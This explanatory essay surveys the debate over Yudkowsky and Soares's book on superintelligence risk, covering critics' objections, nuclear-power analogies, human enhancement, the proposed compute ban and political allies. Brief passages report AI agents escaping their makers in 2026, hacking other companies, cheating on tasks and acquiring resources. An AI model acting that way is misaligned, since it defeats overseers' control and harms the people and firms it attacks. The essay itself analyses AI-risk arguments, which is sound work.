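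Barnett and colleagues' harshest charge is that no observation could count against the theory. Yudkowsky and Soares write that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence about its motives, because its makers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that, by the same reasoning, we should suspect a colleague who brings cookies to the office, since a poisoner might do that too. The comparison is imperfect because we have long experience of colleagues, and nobody selected this one from a huge number of candidates for seeming generous.

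They are right that nothing in the book justifies near-certainty, but that doesn't mean the odds are low. A commenter under a repost of the essay pointed out that a human who became superintelligent might also be very dangerous, so it is little comfort if an AI's vices are human ones. Another argued that some dangerous behavior might appear only in very capable systems, so the case for worrying has to be partly logical. That is a fair defense of the worry, but it also means that evidence from today's systems can't do much to confirm Yudkowsky's estimate.

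Barnett and colleagues also dispute the idea of a single critical try. They argue that cars, planes and electricity became safer because people built successive versions and fixed what went wrong, and that language models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 in the same way. They expect many intermediate stages between an AI that can do nothing and one that can conquer the world, and they give Microsoft as an example of something that is hard to shut down but can't take over the world. The book's supplement answers a similar objection with a story about enslaving dragons. Whether they grow up quickly or slowly, the adult dragons "will all look at each other and nod and then roast you." Barnett and colleagues point out that dragons don't exist, so the story isn't evidence of whether slow growth helps.

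The main disagreement is whether a fix that works on an AI too weak to defeat humanity will still work on one strong enough to do so. Intermediate stages would provide more chances to find out, but a weak system may behave well partly because it is weak. Neither side has settled this. The models that escaped from OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 fit both views, since they did something their makers did not want and their makers survived to study it.

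### Nuclear power and the cost of delay

The accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster, think Yudkowsky is repeating the mistake that held back nuclear power. The best-known statement of this view is in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023), who lists "existential risk" among the names of a six-decade "mass demoralization campaign" against technology. Andreessen recalls that President Nixon called in 1973 for a thousand American nuclear plants by 2000. He blames the precautionary principle for the failure to deploy nuclear power on a large scale, which he considers perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in his lifetime.

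From the New World's *The Enemies of Progress* argues that activists used apocalyptic language and fears about outdated reactors to win the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. They promised sensible guardrails, but the country got the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and what the article calls a de facto ban for 50 years. The parallel with AI is uncomfortable for Yudkowsky, who formed his main ideas before language models existed and also asks governments to step in before disaster happens. The people such rules kill are hard to identify, such as the patient whom an unapproved drug would have saved or the person who breathed coal smoke because nobody built the reactor.

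Andreessen concludes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and he calls the resulting deaths a form of murder. This objection is strongest when made with Yudkowsky's own arithmetic. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that getting advanced AI ten years sooner would prevent 100 million deaths from disease and accidents. A 1 percent chance of killing everyone would cause 80 million deaths on average, so the gamble would save a net 20 million lives on average.

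Andreessen had already attacked the danger itself in *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay that his firm, a16z, published in June 2023. There he calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "category error", because AI is code that people own and control and will no more come alive than a toaster will. He sees one more moral panic in a series that includes electric lighting and the car, compares believers to an apocalyptic cult, and asks what would falsify their hypothesis. He also expects large companies to use any new rules to shut out competitors. (He does grant that "AI notkilleveryoneism" is at least a clear name.)

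Parts of the nuclear history are exaggerated. Historians usually trace the precautionary principle to West German environmental policy in the 1970s, which covered much more than reactors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also licensed two new reactors in Georgia in 2012. In a reply to Andreessen, the economist Quiggin (2023) writes that the principle need not apply everywhere. Many people want drug companies to show in advance that a new medicine is safe, but hardly anyone wants restaurants to do the same for their menus. On that reading, Yudkowsky and Soares are cautious about one field, whatever Soares thinks of the principle in general.

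The larger point about nuclear power still holds after these corrections, and Yudkowsky has no reason to dispute it, since he supports nuclear power. He has to answer that nuclear power and superintelligent AI fail differently. The Chernobyl accident in 1986 was terrible, but the damage was limited, and engineers elsewhere learned from it. However, opponents of nuclear power also believed that their case was exceptional. People can sincerely believe this whether their fear is justified or a panic, so his answer works only if superintelligence really could kill everyone.

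Yudkowsky has a better answer to the talk of panics and cults. When Horgan asked why it was wrong to call such ideas an escapist fantasy, Yudkowsky told him, "you're trying to forecast empirical facts by psychoanalyzing people." Some people will be escapist whether or not the danger is real, so their escapism is little evidence either way. The toaster argument is also weak, because the paperclip machine in the story does its damage by pursuing a goal competently and doesn't need to be alive.

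Yudkowsky addressed lost lives in the same interview, accepting that in one possible world his institute's work was never necessary and the money should have bought mosquito nets to prevent malaria. In another, the nets save children who grow up but then die because nobody solved the alignment problem. He thought the second world was more likely. The same reply applies to medicine, since a cure does much less good for patients whom an AI later kills.

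Delaying AI also postpones its benefits without necessarily losing them. If a ten-year delay led to 100 million deaths, it would still save lives on average if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 1.25 percentage points. Yudkowsky thinks enough time, used well, could lower it by far more than that, while Andreessen thinks the chance is already almost zero. They agree about reactors and the value of saving lives, so their remaining disagreement is again about how likely extinction is. Andreessen needs evidence for his estimate too, and a list of past panics is weak evidence when the risk is everyone's death.

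### Making people smarter instead

Human intelligence augmentation is the technology on Yudkowsky's list that matters most to his argument. In a LessWrong comment, he summed up his message to humanity as "back off and augment", rather than back off and find a clever theory. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, he and Soares write that the alignment problem looks solvable in principle, but people are nowhere near solving it and are not good enough at telling when they have solved it.

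Yudkowsky and Soares draw a comparison with alchemists, who reliably believed they were close to making gold. Scientists can also cling to a bad theory until it plainly fails, which is usually all right because one scientist's mistake doesn't wipe out humanity. With superintelligence, scientists would need to be right in advance. Yudkowsky and Soares think people one or two steps beyond Albert Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann might manage this, because they could notice when they were rationalizing and would stop expecting flawed ideas to work.

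AI companies hope to give this job to AI systems. Yudkowsky and Soares object that an AI able to solve a problem the best human researchers can't would already be smart enough to be dangerous, and that those researchers could not reliably check its answer. Enhanced people would come "pre-aligned", with the same kind of brain and the same basic emotions as everyone else.

Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect enhanced humans to compete with machines. In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, they compare the idea to building a cyborg horse in 1908 to race the Model T. They also don't expect much soon from connecting brains to computers, since a screen already delivers information to the brain quite well. They worry that if neuroscientists began to work out how the brain stores thoughts, AI researchers might use the partial discovery first. The plan therefore depends on stopping the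 race to superintelligence, and the enhanced researchers would then need years or decades. Yudkowsky and Soares call the plan very uncertain and want humanity to try other routes as well.

The plan has obvious difficulties. One reply to Yudkowsky's comment called it OpenAI's plan "but worse", and another asked why enhanced people would care what the people before them wanted. Barnett and colleagues argue that if superintelligent humans would be acceptable, then AIs with similar morals should be too. Yudkowsky and Soares would deny that anyone knows how to build such AIs, but they accept that a small group of brilliant people might try to seize power. They hope to reduce that danger by choosing visibly altruistic people, enhancing them slowly and designing good institutions around them. Critics of transhumanism have the more basic objection that it is a form of eugenics, as the title of Truthdig's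 *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* suggests.

The scope argument would not cover Yudkowsky and Soares's "crack team of genetically engineered supergeniuses" if the engineering happened before birth. Those people could not have agreed to it, so they would not be the voluntary customers of the first steps. The defence would have to be the one that Yudkowsky and Soares give for London's coal, that the benefit to everyone is worth a risk to people who had no choice.

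## How did the name and the pro-technology claim carry into "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"?

Yudkowsky stated the idea behind "AI notkilleveryoneism" plainly well before the book came out. In March 2023, he responded in Time to an open letter that asked AI laboratories to pause for six months. He thought that was far too short, writing that making superhuman AI safe could easily take thirty years, even if "safety" meant only "not killing literally everyone".

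The article also describes how he took some hope from friends' reports that people outside the AI industry, on first hearing of the danger, tended to say "maybe we should not build AGI, then". He found this response saner than anything he had heard in twenty years of trying to persuade the industry. He and Soares wrote their book for people like that. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, describes its intended readers as "the sane and happy majority" who have not read millions of words of argument about AI safety.

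### A sentence instead of a word

The word "notkilleveryoneism" plays no part in how Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) present their case in *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*, if it appears in the book at all. The chapter titles are short and plain, such as "Grown, not crafted" and "We'd lose". The American subtitle is "Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All". The British subtitle, "The Case Against Superintelligent AI", makes it clearer that Yudkowsky and Soares object to one kind of AI.

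A general reader can understand the title without knowing about the disputes over "safety" and "alignment". Jon Bateman, who interviewed Soares for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute, told him that "you don't hide the ball with the title". Aaronson (2026) called the book "self-explanatorily titled" when he announced a talk by Soares in Austin that February. The title also implies that nobody should build the AI, whereas the name "AI notkilleveryoneism" presupposed that somebody would.

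The book's title is less accurate than its argument. The full thesis, quoted by the University of Texas website Ethics Unwrapped, covers only a superintelligence built "using anything remotely like current techniques", a condition the title omits. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a free introduction that Yudkowsky and Soares helped to write, keeps the condition. It also calls human extinction "the expected outcome", which is more cautious than "everyone dies".

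Yudkowsky believes something close to the title. According to *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025), a New York Times profile, he told its reporter when they first met that AI had a 99.5 percent chance of killing him. But the title is a flat forecast, which needs more support than a name like "AI notkilleveryoneism" does. The reviewer who wrote *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* for The Argument agrees with about half of what the authors say and has argued with Yudkowsky about the other half for years. She found that the book "ends up proving a fair bit less than what it states", partly because it relies on two important premises with little argument for them.

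### What is in print and what is online

Yudkowsky and Soares put much of their detailed argument on the book's website, and some reviewers thought this weakened the printed version. Collier found the book more accessible than their earlier writing but "significantly less coherent". Chilson (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, disagrees with nearly everything in the book but also found the online material more coherent.

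The website also has the authors' most direct statement of the pro-technology claim. Their list of favored technologies and their argument from scope are both on a page that answers the question "Are you anti-technology?", so a reader has to look for them.

In the printed book, Yudkowsky and Soares use some older technologies as warnings. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) quotes their complaint that people have often "minimised and ignored" the risk of catastrophe, as they did with leaded petrol and Chernobyl. Someone who likes technology can still use these examples. Refiners eventually took the lead out of petrol and people went on driving, and someone can condemn the way Soviet officials ran Chernobyl while wanting more reactors. But a reader who sees the Chernobyl example in the book and never visits the website could easily think Yudkowsky and Soares oppose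 nuclear power.

The Guardian's reviewer objects that history is also full of predicted catastrophes that never came, from Malthus's warnings about population to the Y2K bug. Yudkowsky once said that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". The reviewer grants that a serial doom-monger can still be right. Both lists are selective and show only that people have both underestimated and overestimated dangers.

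### What would the ban stop?

The ban Yudkowsky and Soares propose is a better test of the pro-technology claim than their examples. In Time, Yudkowsky asked governments to shut down all large GPU clusters and stop all large training runs, worldwide and indefinitely. He wanted governments to cap the computing power anyone could use to train an AI, and to lower the cap as training methods became more efficient. He allowed no exception for governments or armies.

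Yudkowsky did consider one exception to the ban, for AIs trained solely to solve problems in biology and biotechnology. He would forbid training them on text from the internet, or training them far enough that they started talking or planning. He said he "might" allow this if he had complete freedom to write the laws, but would drop the exception immediately if it complicated matters at all.

According to Chilson's review, the book proposes that governments monitor powerful computers, forbid anyone from owning more than eight of the most advanced GPUs (about what a single AI server holds) without oversight, and make AI research a crime. An international coalition would destroy rogue data centers by "cyberattacks or sabotage or conventional airstrikes", even at some risk of nuclear war. Yudkowsky and Soares write that these measures "won't make much of a difference in most people's daily lives".

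That is plausible for phones, laptops and most existing software, but Chilson mentions no exemption for biology. A hospital could presumably keep a large diagnostic system if it accepted inspectors, since the limit on GPUs applies only to computers without oversight. The restriction on research would be a bigger problem, because a method that makes a medical AI cheaper to train may do the same for a dangerous one. Even if Yudkowsky and Soares object to only one technology, their ban would also slow down many useful related technologies.

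They would not let even a trusted group continue frontier AI development. In September 2025, MIRI considered a single, tightly controlled international project, with all other frontier development banned, and concluded that "by far the likeliest outcome of this is that we all die."

### The objection from supporters of technology

In his review for Reason, an American libertarian magazine, Chilson calls the ban "astoundingly casual authoritarianism" and says it would put the world on a permanent wartime footing to suppress a technology that already improves health and productivity. He does not mention the authors' support for reactors or cryonics, and he has little reason to. He judges them by what they would forbid, and their support for other technologies does not reduce the harm he expects from the ban.

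Chilson mainly disputes the danger itself. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares assume what they need to prove by defining intelligence as both predicting the world and steering it. An economist can understand a market without directing it, and Google Maps can predict a journey without driving the car. He says that language models only predict, and that the parts of an "agent" that set goals and carry out plans are ordinary software that engineers design and understand.

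The authors reply online that the two abilities overlap, because good prediction sometimes requires action, such as running an experiment. Chilson answers that a system that can't run experiments will predict less well. He is right that a definition can't show that every intelligent system will try to control the world. But AI companies are deliberately building systems that act, so the dispute no longer depends on the definition.

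Chilson's statement that the tools have "no ability to act in the world" is also hard to reconcile with later events. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) report in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a LessWrong post subtitled "One Year Closer", that agents at OpenAI began breaking loose in May 2026 and were hacking other companies by July. These agents also cheated on tasks and acquired resources. This does not prove that a superintelligence would kill everyone.

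Chilson's point about complex systems is stronger. Markets predict and steer, nobody fully understands them, and they have made people richer. He expects markets, societies and ecosystems to push back against an AI that tried to run the world, and he notes that no computer, however fast, can efficiently predict some systems. This is a good reason to doubt that a superintelligence could control everything in detail. But it would not need such control to do terrible damage, and it might not depend on people the way markets depend on their traders.

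### The charge of a hidden program

Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of transhumanism, attacks the book from the opposite side in Truthdig. Torres argues that Yudkowsky and Soares write as if nobody should ever build superintelligence, when they want people to build it once they know how to control it. On this view, the title should say that everyone will die if anyone builds it *in the near future*. Torres thinks they omit that qualifier because the future they hope for belongs to "posthumans", technologically altered or digital descendants who would replace our species.

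Torres has evidence for the first part. In a 2024 report, MIRI said that never building smarter-than-human systems "would be tragic", and that humanity should build them only once it knows how to do so safely. In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares write that "humanity could still decide not to build it", which many readers will take as permanent advice. Readers who support the ban might reasonably want to know that Yudkowsky and Soares hope to lift it one day.

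"Hide" is still too strong. MIRI published the footnote itself, and in 2022 Soares wrote in public that humanity must eventually build superintelligence. The website openly supports making people smarter. The book's stated thesis includes the condition about current techniques that Torres accuses the title of concealing. Torres's claim that Yudkowsky and Soares want superintelligence "as quickly as possible" is also misleading, because Yudkowsky told Time's readers that the safety work could take thirty years.

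The remarks about posthumans are more awkward for Yudkowsky. He told the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram that he was not worried about "being replaced by a better organism", only that the replacement would not be better. In another conversation he said he would sacrifice all of humanity if that were the only reliable way to get superintelligences that care about each other and have fun, but added that humanity does not face this choice. Readers who consider everyone's death the worst possible outcome may still be surprised that one of the book's authors would accept it under any conditions.

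Torres reads too much into some of Yudkowsky's other remarks. Yudkowsky once wondered aloud whether people might "clear all the humans off the Earth" and leave it as a park, which Torres takes as a plan to eliminate the species. But in the same conversation, Yudkowsky saw a case for letting people who are already alive choose eternal youth without changes to their brains, which suggests he imagined them living somewhere else.

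In *AI Safety, Explained*, Torres (2026) extends the charge to the whole field "as traditionally conceived". Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002, and Torres reads it as meaning any event that would prevent a utopia of digital posthumans. Torres reasons that if alignment means avoiding such events, then an aligned AI is one that brings about the utopia. Yudkowsky's standard doesn't fit this argument. In *AGI Ruin* he counted an AI as aligned if it left any survivors, and the name he chose for the work refers only to survival. Torres is right that many founders of the field hoped for a posthuman future, but people can work to prevent extinction without sharing that hope.

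Torres agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that an uncontrollable superintelligence would probably kill everyone. But Torres does not think anyone could ever control a superintelligence, and therefore wants a permanent ban.

### The book's allies

On 3 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders announced legislation to permanently ban superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes him as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. Because he wants the ban to be permanent, Sanders is closer to Torres than to Yudkowsky and Soares, who want a ban that ends when the problem is solved.

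The book had already attracted an unusually mixed group of admirers. Yudkowsky and Soares quote praise on its website from Jon Wolfsthal, a former White House national security aide, and the actor Mark Ruffalo. In the anniversary post of 16 September 2026, Yudkowsky and colleagues list the television host Whoopi Goldberg, the nationalist broadcaster Steve Bannon and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. They also report that Representative Brad Sherman held up the book in Congress in January 2026.

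Sanders and Bannon had appeared at the same Washington event the day before the post. Curi (2026), in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*, treated the event as a sign that AI was disrupting the usual political alliances. Shepard and Birnbaum (2026), in *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon*, report that both men attacked AI billionaires for moving too fast, but Sanders wanted Congress to act while Bannon wanted an order from President Trump. The Jerusalem Post's *Steve Bannon sides with progressive Democrats in battle over AI data centers* reports that Bannon also joined progressives in seeking restrictions on data centers.

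Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had announced a bill for a moratorium on AI data centers in March. The announcement from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, presents it as a pause "to ensure the safety of humanity". Legislators in at least twelve states had also introduced moratoria, but Sanders was one of the few politicians to base one on AI safety. Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* describes his concern as sincere and mentions his conversations with Yudkowsky.

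Others who feared extinction were less comfortable with the bill. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* observed that spring that the new popular anger about AI was "not quite working out" as safety advocates had hoped. One worry was that a ban on data centers would appeal mainly to people who disliked their use of water and electricity. Sanders said that people had called him a luddite for proposing the bill. Yudkowsky had little reason to call it too broad, since in 2023 he had wanted to shut down the large clusters that already existed.

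The allies disagree with him more about other technologies. In his 2020 presidential campaign, Sanders proposed ending license renewals for American nuclear plants. Bannon's program *War Room* has had a "transhumanism editor", Joe Allen, who wrote a book attacking transhumanism. Yudkowsky and Soares champion both nuclear energy and human enhancement. When Yudkowsky and colleagues named Bannon among the book's admirers in 2026, they did not mention these disagreements. They offered 1,000 free electronic copies and asked readers to pass them on, because "we need all hands on deck".
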